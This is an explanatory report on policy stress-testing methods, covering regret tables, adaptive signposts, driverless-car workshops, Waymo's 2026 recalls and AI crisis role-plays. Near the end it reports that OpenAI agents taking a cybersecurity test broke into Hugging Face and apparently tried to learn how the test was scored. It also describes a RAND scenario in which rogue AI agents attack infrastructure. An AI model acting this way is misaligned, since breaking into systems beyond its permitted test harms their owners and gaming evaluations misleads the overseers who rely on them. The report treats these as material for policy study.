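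*Policy Stress-testing* (2024), a worksheet for facilitators, allots two hours and 25 minutes to this. After a short introduction to the scenarios and the policy options, participants split up, ideally into one group per scenario. They spend an hour deciding whether each option is robust, redundant or in need of modification in their scenario, which they may not change to make an option they like succeed. The facilitator then puts the results in a table, with options down the side and scenarios across the top.

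The Government Office for Science left all UK government action out of its AI scenarios so that departments could use them to test possible actions. If a scenario already included a new AI regulator, nobody could use it to test whether creating one would help.

This kind of test can be done without a workshop. Two economists at Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), rated eleven policies for durability across scenarios, among other criteria, in *Economic Policy for AGI*. In a workshop, four groups working separately may mean four different things by "robust", so a common scale of harm makes their verdicts easier to compare.

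### A licence for delivery fleets

Suppose a government has to choose between three policies for driverless delivery fleets. An open licence lets any company whose vehicles pass a test run as many as it likes. A conditional licence caps the size of each fleet, requires crash reports and lets the regulator stop the vehicles. The third policy is a five-year ban.

Participants score the harm from each option in the four societies from the two-by-two grid, where 0 is negligible and 10 is severe. They count injuries and lost jobs, and also the harm to people who go without deliveries, so even the ban does some harm. The scores below are invented. The figures in brackets are regrets, calculated as:

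regret = harm from this option − harm from the best option in the same society

| Option | Strong regulator, high trust | Strong regulator, low trust | Weak regulator, high trust | Weak regulator, low trust | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | 2 (0) | 5 (1) | 9 (4) | 10 (5) | 5 |
| Conditional licence | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 6 (1) | 1 |
| Five-year ban | 7 (5) | 5 (1) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) | 5 |

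The open licence is best if the regulator is strong and trusted, and the ban is best if it is weak and distrusted. Either could turn out 5 points worse than the best option, while the conditional licence is never more than 1 point worse, so it is the safest choice for a government that does not know which society it will get.

A fair objection to this rule is that it ignores probabilities. A government that is nearly certain there will be a strong, trusted regulator would do slightly better with the open licence. If the other three societies are equally likely, the open licence has the lower expected harm only when the chance of a strong, trusted regulator is above 75%.

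Now suppose that the government issues open licences first and adds the conditions only after fleets have spread. Companies must refit thousands of vehicles, and shops that closed their own delivery services cannot easily reopen them. The conditions now cost 4 more points of harm in every society:

| Option | Strong regulator, high trust | Strong regulator, low trust | Weak regulator, high trust | Weak regulator, low trust |
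|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the open licence | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Add conditions late | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Imposing the conditions late is worse than the open licence in two societies and no better in the other two. The government still has the legal power to impose them at that stage but would gain nothing by using it, so the decision point lies before the fleets spread.

A government has less time to set licence conditions when it is uncertain about the society. Suppose each year of delay adds 1 point to the harm from the conditions. A government that knew its regulator would be weak could wait almost four years and still do better with conditions than without. One that did not know, and chose the licence with the lower greatest regret, could wait only a year and a half. At that point both licences have a greatest regret of 2.5, and afterwards the open licence has the lower one.

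Participants in the July workshop made a similar argument about real AI agents. The strongest objections in the global discussions were to a proposal to pause agents already in use and review their effects. Partnership on AI reports that participants thought it made more sense to address the risks through design and regulation before deployment than to try to withdraw the systems afterward.

### When does a policy stop working?

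The licensing table assumes that the government chooses only once. Adaptive pathways, a method that planners developed largely for flooding and water supply, allows for a series of choices. Participants agree on a goal, such as a maximum number of injuries a year, and work out the conditions under which each policy would no longer meet it. They then draw the policies as lines on a diagram similar to a metro map. Each line ends where its policy would fail, and interchanges show possible switches between policies. Finally, participants choose a signpost, which is a measure to monitor, and the reading at which someone must start to switch policies.

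That reading has to come well before the failure. Suppose the regulator's inspectors can keep up with at most 2,000 delivery robots, and new rules take eight months to pass. If the fleet grows by 100 robots a month, the government must start work on the rules when the fleet reaches 1,200. If the fleet doubles every four months, it will quadruple in those eight months, so the government must start at 500.

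*Dynamic Adaptive Policymaking for the Sustainable City* (Walker and Marchau, 2016) applies a closely related method to autonomous taxis. For AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, chose which indicators to use as signposts by looking at what people disagree about. One camp expects unreliable systems to slow adoption by companies, another expects AI to create many new jobs, and a third fears that AI will take over whole jobs. An indicator is worth tracking if the camps expect different readings from it.

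A current proposal shows why the choice of signpost matters. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises a suggestion by the AI company Anthropic for three tiers of help for people who lose work to AI. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now. More generous unemployment insurance would follow if unemployment reached the level of a recession, and payments resembling a universal basic income would come only with unprecedented unemployment. Unemployment is a practical signpost because governments already measure it. But it would not trigger the later tiers in the Partnership's Slow future, where people lose hours and security while the unemployment rate hardly moves. Adding a measure of hours worked or unstable income would help detect these losses.

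Some groups at the July workshop wanted trigger points of this kind to expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. That is a good reason to pass the automatic rule early, but it also suggests that governments may not.

Finding a decision point also requires somebody to be watching for it. In *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a talk for Australia's defence research agency, Pincombe uses the example of HMS Glorious, a British aircraft carrier that German warships sank off Norway in June 1940. The British had ignored radio traffic analysis that pointed to the German ships, and the carrier had no aircraft on patrol and no lookout in the crow's nest.

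### What goes wrong, and what helps

Participants can write "the authorities tighten the rules" on a timeline without noticing that no authority has the power to do so. Park and Villalobos, two RAND researchers, observe that cities can feel like bystanders when companies roll out new transport technology, even though the cities are responsible for its safety.

Even when a university's documents name an official, they may not provide a workable route to a decision. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) searched 133 public documents from five Western Australian universities for an accountable response to 15 scenarios, which made 75 cases. The documents provided a workable route in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted people, 4 of the 25 where people delegated tasks to it, and none of the 25 where it acted on its own authority. In 50 of the 75 cases, they named a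 role in general terms but gave its holder inadequate criteria or procedures. Poudyal did all the coding alone and used only public documents, so some universities may be better prepared than these results suggest.

Participants can check a proposed decision point by writing down the office that would decide, its legal power, the criteria it would use and the procedure it would follow, and then asking someone from that office whether this is right. If nobody has the power, the decision point comes earlier, when a legislature can still create that power.

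Backcasting builds hindsight into the exercise by telling participants the ending at the start, and people who know how a story ends tend to see each step as leading there. Pincombe warns that scenarios built as chains of cause and effect can also make early warnings look more useful than they are, because a warning is easy to spot when you already know what it points to.

Hindsight can also enter when someone writes up the day. In their account of the June 2024 discussions, Lempert and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that useful AI may need much less capital than people thought. DeepSeek became famous for this in January 2025, so the remark was probably added later. It is harmless there, but a reader could easily credit the participants with foresight they did not have.

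To reduce hindsight bias, facilitators can ask at each step what else might have happened, and have one group work forward without knowing the ending. They can then show that group the proposed signpost and ask what the group would have concluded from it. Keeping dated notes separate from later commentary reduces the same bias in the write-up.

Scores can make guesses look precise. The 9 points of harm given to an open licence, for example, record a judgement that could be wrong, so it is useful to check how wrong the scores would have to be to change the answer. In the licensing example, a single score would have to be off by at least 4 points for another option to draw level, but two smaller errors could have the same effect. With a strong, trusted regulator, the conditional licence and the ban would tie if the conditional licence did 5 points of harm instead of 3 and the ban did 5 instead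 of 7.

Participants should therefore score separately before they talk, and the facilitator should record the range as well as the middle value. If the preferred option changes within that range, the group should report this as something to research. The group should also not average scores across the four tests, because a choice with an excellent signpost but no actor is not a decision point. Similarly, Poudyal refused to combine scores because a clear principle cannot make up for having nobody authorised to decide.

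Considering too few futures can change which option looks safest. Suppose someone at the licensing workshop proposes a fifth society, in which attackers can seize a whole fleet at once through its software. Crash reports and a cap on numbers hardly help there, so the group scores the harm at 10 for the open licence, 9 for the conditional licence and 3 for the ban. The greatest regrets become 7, 6 and 5, so the ban is now the safest option, even though none of the original scores was wrong.

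Pincombe thinks the worst problems are likely to come from critical variables that nobody has identified. Near the end of the session, everyone can describe a believable society in which the leading option fails badly, and the group can then try to repair the option. This is more useful than adding futures indefinitely, because a determined participant can invent a society that defeats any policy. For example, if the conditional licence also required a manual shutdown that attackers could not override, its harm in the fifth society might fall from 9 to 7. If the shutdown did not add to the harm in the other societies, the licence's greatest regret would be 4, and it would again be the safest choice.

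## What did the exercises on driverless vehicles find?

Driverless vehicles are a useful test case because there are now real events to compare with the exercises. Between 2018 and 2020, when few people had ridden in a driverless car, several groups imagined streets full of them. By November 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

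### The Driverless Cars Emulsion

Glenn Lyons, a transport professor at UWE Bristol, set up the Driverless Cars Emulsion because people who loved driverless cars rarely talked to people who hated them. The name comes from mixing oil and water. *Driverless cars* (Lyons, 2020) reports on six one-day workshops held around the UK between July and November 2019, with 109 participants and 17 facilitators. When they applied, about half of the participants had described themselves as agnostic about driverless cars, a quarter as evangelists and fewer than a fifth as opponents. The organisers divided each workshop into four groups and mixed views as evenly as they could. They showed no pictures of driverless cars, in case the images swayed anyone.

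In the morning, two groups in each city wrote a plausible utopia for 2050 and the other two wrote a plausible dystopia, which made 24 scenarios. In "reclaimed streets", a utopia from the London workshop, driverless cars need so little parking that the city can narrow its roads, and regulation makes the cars complement public transport. In "escape from London", a dystopia from the same workshop, travel is also safer, but the streets suit the cars, pedestrians can't walk where they like, and investment has moved from public transport to driverless cars. The technology works in both futures, and the main difference is what public authorities do with it. Participants recognised that many utopias relied on strong government, which some found hard to believe in.

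In the afternoon, participants who had written dystopias used the Three Horizons method to work out how to get from the present to a utopia, and those who had written utopias worked out how to reach a dystopia. Planning a disaster felt strange to participants who were used to solving problems, but it raised much the same issues. Groups planning a utopia listed governments' inability to influence events as an obstacle, while groups planning a dystopia listed a lack of political will and regulation as an opportunity. They also saw business as usual as a route to dystopia.

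Each participant then proposed two principles for getting the benefits of driverless cars and avoiding the harms. Lyons grouped the proposals from all six workshops into ten.

At the start and end of the day, participants put a sticky note with their name on a wall chart to show how far they agreed that driverless cars "are a great opportunity for society". They also reported whether they had moved:

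| Workshop | More negative | More positive | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Birmingham | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Leeds | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Edinburgh | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Manchester | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| London | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| All six | 36 | 14 | 52 |

Over twice as many people became more negative about driverless cars as became more positive, although in London more people became positive than negative. About half of participants did not change their view, and considerably more of these leaned in favour than against, so the overall shift doesn't mean that most participants ended the day opposed. However, nearly three quarters of participants doubted that driverless cars would have realised their "great opportunity" by 2050.

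### Why did they become more negative?

If the 50 people who moved had each tossed a coin to choose a direction, a split this uneven would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. That calculation treats them as independent, which they weren't after spending a day talking to each other, but the shift is probably real.

Participants said they changed their minds because they had underestimated how many problems would have to be solved first. Several wrote that the benefits would depend on regulation they did not expect to get. That is a sensible reason, and it reflects doubts about government more than about the vehicles.

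The format may also have influenced participants' answers. Lyons observes that dystopian thinking came easily because participants could take today's congestion or poor bus services and imagine them getting worse. One cheerful participant preferred the dystopian table for this reason. If trouble is easier to imagine than success, a day divided equally between the two could leave people gloomier whatever the true risks are. The wall chart was also public, so some people may have adjusted their answers to fit in with the group. There was no comparison group that spent the day reading about driverless cars, or discussing them without the scenarios, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

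The participants were also unusual in that they chose to come and most already dealt with driverless cars in their jobs. The organisers tried to attract technology companies, but hardly any came, and no carmakers did. Participants suspected that the strongest supporters and opponents had stayed away, and one wished for "a few more extreme mavericks". The findings therefore reflect the reactions of open-minded British transport professionals, and engineers or taxi drivers might have reacted quite differently.

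Lyons also asked participants to assume that fully driverless cars would be a significant part of transport by 2050. This assumption kept the discussion on society rather than on whether the technology would work. But it left out the choice of whether to allow the cars at all, and gave participants little reason to think about cars that work well most of the time but fail in unusual situations.

Lyons later published the study in the peer-reviewed journal *Futures* as *The driverless cars emulsion* (2022), and reported that the study had produced new learning and changed perspectives. The paper draws on the same six workshops, so it is not independent evidence.

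### Are the ten principles decision points?

None of the ten principles passes all four tests of a decision point. Three come close because each describes something a public body could do or not do.

| Principle | What participants wanted | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A national strategy that sets the goals driverless cars should serve | Aim |
| Regulation | Enough regulation to put the other principles into practice | Aim |
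| Safety | A measurable improvement for every road user, and a regulator with a duty to act if there is none | Close |
| Modal hierarchy | Priority for walking, cycling and public transport | Aim |
| Equity | Cars that people can use whatever their age, ability, income or location | Aim |
| Environment | Cleaner air and lower carbon emissions from transport as a whole | Aim |
| Efficiency | Fuller cars that take up less road and parking space | Aim |
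| Pricing | Variable charges that public authorities can adjust | Close |
| Data | Operating data shared in the public interest, with an accountable body in charge of access | Close |
| Partnership | A culture of collaboration between public and private organisations | Aim |

The safety principle comes closest. It asks for a baseline measurement, continued monitoring and a regulator that must act if safety does not clearly improve, so it has options and the beginnings of a signpost. But participants didn't say which regulator, how much improvement was enough or by when. They also left out the pricing principle's natural deadline. Road charges would be much harder to introduce once millions of people had bought driverless cars and got used to free roads.

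The data principle is the easiest to turn into a decision point. For example, before the British government issues its first permit for a driverless taxi service, it must decide whether to require operators to report every time a car enters a closed road. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that Britain had opened a route to driverless permits in May but that no one had used it. If that is still true, the government can set this condition before any company has built a service on the assumption that it won't have to report these entries.

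The participants produced principles rather than decision points partly because Lyons asked them for principles. A facilitator who wanted decision points would have needed another hour in which each group chose a principle and wrote down the office responsible, the choice it faced and the deadline.

### What did other formats add?

Members of the public partly moved in the opposite direction from the Emulsion's professionals. Kantar Public's *Future Roads* (2018) describes a dialogue for the UK Department for Transport with 99 people, mostly road users, 88 of whom attended all three workshops. Over two and a half days, they learned about new road technologies, talked to experts and reacted to scenarios for 2030 and 2050. At first, many could not imagine letting a machine drive. By the end, they thought driverless cars were much closer to reality and accepted some of the safety claims, though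 many still saw little benefit for themselves.

The public started out doubtful and learned about the technology, while the professionals already knew about it and spent a day on its side effects. A shift in opinion during a workshop may therefore reflect what the organisers presented to participants as much as anything about driverless cars.

The public dialogue also exposed a weakness in the Emulsion's utopias. Many of them have fewer privately owned cars, and several rely on shared fleets or charges for travel. But most people in the dialogue wanted their own car, disliked the idea of sharing a small vehicle with strangers, and strongly preferred incentives to charges. Transport planners could easily agree on a future that most drivers would reject. Participants also worried about jobs, hacking, extra congestion from empty cars, and the transition period when automated and ordinary vehicles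 would share the roads.

TAS-S, Lancaster University's project on the security of autonomous systems, held a much more optimistic workshop with National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main roads. The workshop used backcasting to explore three visions of 2033, and the researchers deliberately made room for utopian thinking. In one vision, National Highways leads public engagement on autonomous vehicles. In another, it manages data for manufacturers, regulators and the public. In the third, it leads the use of autonomous construction machinery.

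This was the last of three workshops in a year-long project. Deville and Moffat report in *Bringing ELSI Principles and Creative Methods to National Highways* that staff came to see how their organisation might go from building and maintaining roads to managing data, which would bring new legal and security problems. This finding is more useful than a general principle because it concerns one organisation that can act on it. But the public description does not identify a choice with a deadline, and a workshop about an organisation's preferred futures is a poor way to find out how its plans might fail.

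The more than 400 people surveyed by the Lancaster team were less positive. Only about one in five supported driverless vehicles on UK roads, and around two thirds had concerns about autonomous machines for building and maintaining roads. Many of their concerns were about people rather than machines, including how others might use the technology (28%).

*Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of about two hours in which 12 researchers who study how people interact with autonomous vehicles challenged each other's solutions. Two groups drew cards, wrote a story about a person and a vehicle, and picked something that could go wrong. Each group then split into designers, who proposed a technical fix, and policymakers, who proposed a rule. Next, the designers looked for ways to obey the rule and still cause harm,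 while the policymakers wrote rules that undermined the fix. Both teams then revised their own proposals, and each group discussed what had changed.

One group imagined a seven-year-old boy adopted by a street-cleaning vehicle. Its policymakers offered subsidies to manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with humans. The designers complied, but added a button that let people turn off the recording of conflicts. The policymakers then required government-built conflict detection in every vehicle, which created a surveillance problem. The other group imagined a corrupt police officer who delayed his patrol car's software updates to hide his misconduct. Its policymakers proposed that only officers who had passed a test could operate the cars, but the designers showed that checking an officer's identity or licence at one moment does not show how the officer will behave later.

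Yu and colleagues conclude that the interventions moved harm to other people, places or times instead of removing it. The game was almost certain to produce this result because participants had to find new harms in every proposal, so it can't show how often real policies backfire. But it is a way to find loopholes before a rule takes effect, which neither the Emulsion nor the National Highways visions attempted.

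### Safety, from the viewpoint of late 2026

Some Emulsion participants remarked on how little they had discussed safety. Lyons suggests they assumed driverless cars would be safer and moved on to the wider consequences. By contrast, Future Agenda's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which draws on eight workshops and six discussions around the world, lists safety among the significant open questions. Those events included leaders of the American driverless vehicle industry, which may help explain the difference.

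The Emulsion participants' assumption about crashes looks right so far. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, reported by Sataua, found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles.

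Waymo nevertheless lost access to California's freeways in November 2026, though not because of a crash. It had started offering passengers freeway rides in the state a year earlier. It paused them in May after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

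The fix did not work well enough. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

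*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two later recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says none of these lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

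### What did participants foresee?

Waymo's cars had trouble when people changed the rules on the spot by closing a lane or signalling by hand. None of the Emulsion's 24 scenarios mentions roadworks or police directing traffic. The closest is an Edinburgh dystopia in which driverless cars work only in certain favourable conditions and places. In one of the Bristol utopias, the police have much less to do because the machines obey the rules.

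The Emulsion's participants had been told to imagine cars that could drive themselves anywhere, so they had no particular reason to bring up a badly marked lane closure. A lack of expertise probably does not explain the omission, because they included a traffic manager from Devon County Council and a planner from Highways England (now National Highways). National Highways' vision of autonomous construction covered the machines doing the roadworks, not the cars driving past them. Participants in the public dialogue came nearer to the problem when they worried about the transition period, but Waymo could not have worked out what to test from such a general worry.

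The omission also affects the Emulsion's best principle. A regulator that measured safety only by crashes would have concluded in autumn 2026 that Waymo was doing very well. California acted because the cars kept entering construction zones. Those incidents are a better signpost for this danger because they happen before anyone gets hurt. Participants who had spent an hour on how a safe car might still endanger a road worker could well have suggested counting them.

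Participants were right that regulation would matter, but their pessimism about whether governments could control the cars does not fit California so far. The state could restrict freeway driving without restricting the service on city streets. This resembles the conditional licence in the delivery example, where the regulator keeps the power to stop the vehicles. California has not yet had to use that power on a fleet that a whole city depends on, which would be much harder than using it on a few thousand robotaxis.

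Yu and colleagues' idea of shifting harm applies here too. Some passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway will now ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars also crash less than human drivers on freeways, the ban could protect road workers but lead to more injuries among passengers. Nobody can settle this from the overall crash figures, which probably come mostly from city streets.

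The Emulsion also missed how much human help the cars would need, because Lyons had limited it to fully driverless travel. Reimer points out that Waymo relies on remote staff who step in when a car has a problem. Participants in a 2026 workshop on driverless cars would need to ask who these staff are, how many cars each one supports and what happens if the connection fails.

Most of the other fears that participants raised in the Emulsion are still impossible to judge. They imagined sprawling suburbs, lonely passengers, failing bus services and people who hardly walk any more. These harms would take many years to develop and require far more driverless cars than the few thousand that Waymo runs. The same is true of the benefits, such as turning car parks into public space.

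Events in the United States are also an imperfect test of scenarios from British workshops. American cities have different roads, laws and public transport, and Lyons asked participants about their own regions in 2050 rather than California in 2026. The scenarios may also seem more accurate than they were, because 24 scenarios with many features each are bound to contain something that resembles later events.

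Britain will be a fairer test, but there is little evidence yet. London's first robotaxis started in September 2026 with humans still in the driver's seat (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses the criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in the city. These include congestion and accessibility, which Emulsion participants discussed at length, and how the cars interact with the emergency services, which appears in none of the 24 scenarios or ten principles.

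## What have role-play exercises about advanced AI found?

Researchers can test exercises on advanced AI against far fewer real events than exercises on driverless cars. The best-documented ones are role-plays. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue that role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another and where nobody can list the options in advance. A race between governments and companies to build powerful AI meets both conditions.

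### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox helped build Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to develop advanced AI. In early versions, players chose their own roles and could try any action they thought of, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how the world works. From 2019, the designers added fixed teams, scores and a set of technologies to discover.

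Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, usually an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Every team has a budget, some research capacity, and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A turn covers two years:

1. The facilitator describes the world, including new AI products, the problems they have caused and a score for global stability.
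2. The teams negotiate.
3. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It commits to these choices without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep either part secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, using the scores, dice and a good deal of judgement. All the teams hear the public results, and the facilitator deals with secret moves privately.

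For example, the US government might use its two actions on visas for AI researchers and a deal with Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons. Alphabet opens research centres abroad and puts most of its capacity into more powerful models. Tencent pays for university scholarships and works on AI safety. The Chinese government blocks Taiwan's chip exports and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet's network. The facilitator sets China's cyber power against Alphabet's and rolls the dice. If the attack succeeds, China gets Alphabet's latest research, and Alphabet may start the next turn believing it is still ahead.

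With a limit of two actions, a government worried about unemployment, disinformation, Taiwan and AI safety has to leave two of these problems for later.

The game divides research into two areas, language and AI that learns by trial and error, each with several levels. At the top is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system has to roll dice to determine whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one and any of the systems is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone.

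### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most of their evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a record form after each game, but has forms for only 17 games.

A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators their own old forms to reread. The facilitators listed their observations separately, then met to group them into themes. Listing them separately was a sensible precaution, though the three had been sharing lessons for years. In the study, "common" describes the facilitators' shared impression, not a count.

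Role-play exercises about advanced AI have consistently found that governments usually react too late. Global stability typically starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Some government players are still working on misinformation and data rules when companies are close to a top-level system. Others act firmly on AI safety early in the game, then turn to other goals and don't come back to it.

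This result is partly a product of the design, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. But the rules let governments do either, so it is still informative that most players spent their actions on national advantage or on problems that had already appeared.

The teams rarely reached agreements, and when they left negotiations until the end, they usually ran out of time. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build the top-level system together, somebody usually cheated. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Being asked may well have given some players the idea of cheating. The rules also guaranteed that verification would help, so the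 games are no evidence that it would work in reality.

Cybersecurity often decided who won. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in many games, and players who had done well for hours found near the end that a rival had taken everything. Surprisingly often, either the American or the Chinese side led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which gave the side behind in research both a reason and the means to steal. Thefts in the last turn were especially dangerous because they changed the race when nobody had time to respond.

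Players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than sending troops, and they could build up cyber power in secret. The facilitators thought this made building up cyber power more destabilising than building up hard power, which rivals could see happening.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a top-level system the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team accepted, even though many players were worried about AI safety and almost every game had at least one team that championed safety.

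Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached the top level, and those games frequently ended better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic, but together the two results suggest that players could stop while the top level was some way off but not once it was within reach.

### Which choices came too late?

The study makes recommendations but doesn't set them out as decision points. Four of its patterns can be turned into decision points with a little work:

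| What went wrong | Who could choose | The choice | When it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival stole the leading model | The company's board, or a government that can give it orders | Protect the model against foreign intelligence services, at some cost in speed, or rely on ordinary security | When the company has a model worth stealing |
| A party to an agreement cheated | The US and Chinese governments | Start developing inspection methods together, or wait until a treaty is urgent | When either side thinks it is about to win |
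| A company deployed despite safety concerns | A regulator, or the companies jointly | Fix the test results that would stop a deployment and give an outsider the power to enforce them, or leave it to the company | When a competitor is close behind |
| A government took over a company in a hurry | The US Congress | Pass a law on when and how the government may do this, with safeguards, or leave it to emergency powers | When the companies are powerful enough to block it |

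The last row is close to the study's own advice, which is to assess nationalisation early so that no government has to improvise it.

All four decision points have an actor, different options and a deadline, but the signpost is harder to establish. A company can tell from its own tests that it has a model worth stealing, but a government may not find out for months, and in the game a team can do its research in secret. Requiring companies to report certain test results to the government would provide the missing signpost for at least three of the four. Whether to adopt that requirement is itself a decision point, and it comes before the others.

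A more doubtful pattern is that China tends to be the more cautious and consistent government in these games. Most players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The rules also favour China. An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass an extra check representing Congress or the courts, while China can usually nationalise one without it. The pattern is better evidence of how Western players and designers picture China than of how the Chinese government behaves.

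### The day after

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players are on one team. The facilitator acts as National Security Advisor, and the organisers have written both the crisis and a list of possible responses. This makes the exercises short and easy to repeat, but they lack the live opponent that Schelling thought essential, so the surprises come from the script or from colleagues. RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people for each two-hour run.

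Robot Insurgency, a scenario about driverless vehicles, robots and rogue agents, was run four times in spring 2025. Players first wanted to know who had attacked, which Smith and colleagues withheld during the first half. The answer mattered because many players wanted to mobilise quickly to deter China from moving on Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. A government can hardly do both at once, and mobilising against China by mistake could start a war with the country whose help it needs.

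Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options. That label is premature, because isolating the wrong data centre could, for example, cut off a hospital, and players also said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

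In the second half, when players learned that AI agents were behind the attack, they wanted to hit back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet systems that everyone else was planning to use. In two runs, players could not agree on what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the government needed for the recovery.

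A much smaller loss of control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats the break-in as a sign of a new age in cyber strategy. Robot Insurgency began with a national emergency and an unknown attacker, whereas the real agents came from a known company's test. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

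The Two Moonshots exercise is about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the first half, US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second half, an American company says it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for support. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

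The players' advice depended on two beliefs they already held. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took aggressive options more seriously, even ones that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, because they defined AGI differently.

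A two-hour meeting can show that one question, whether a lead in AGI would last, matters more than most others officials might study. The meeting can't settle that question, but an analyst could then spend a year on it. The exercise also suggests that the US government needs to decide what evidence it will accept, and who will check it, before any company claims to have reached AGI. If it waits, it will be setting the standard under pressure from a company that wants money and a rival that may be catching up.

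*Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of these sets, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

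That preference is useful because it doesn't depend on winning either argument. Early warning helps against both natural and artificial outbreaks. But it doesn't prevent a release, so a government that funded only surveillance would be choosing to act only after one had happened.

Shamir and colleagues used the same method for their European cabinet exercises. In the first half, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has backed, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government can respond by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helps, because criminals can switch to the new model, which nobody can recall.

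### What did they wish they had settled earlier?

| Exercise | What players couldn't tell during the crisis | What they wanted in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Who had attacked, and which machines to shut down | Rapid analysis of AI agents, a way to shut down selected systems with the manufacturers' help, backup infrastructure, a private channel to China |
| Two Moonshots | Whether claims about AGI were true, and whether the first country to get there would stay ahead | Government staff who can assess such claims, a framework for working with AI companies |
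| Viral Uplift | How far AI had changed the biological threat | Disease surveillance and early warning, monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous capabilities |
| European exercises | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and how dangerous the model was | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, independent evaluation of AI models, a review of national cyberdefences |

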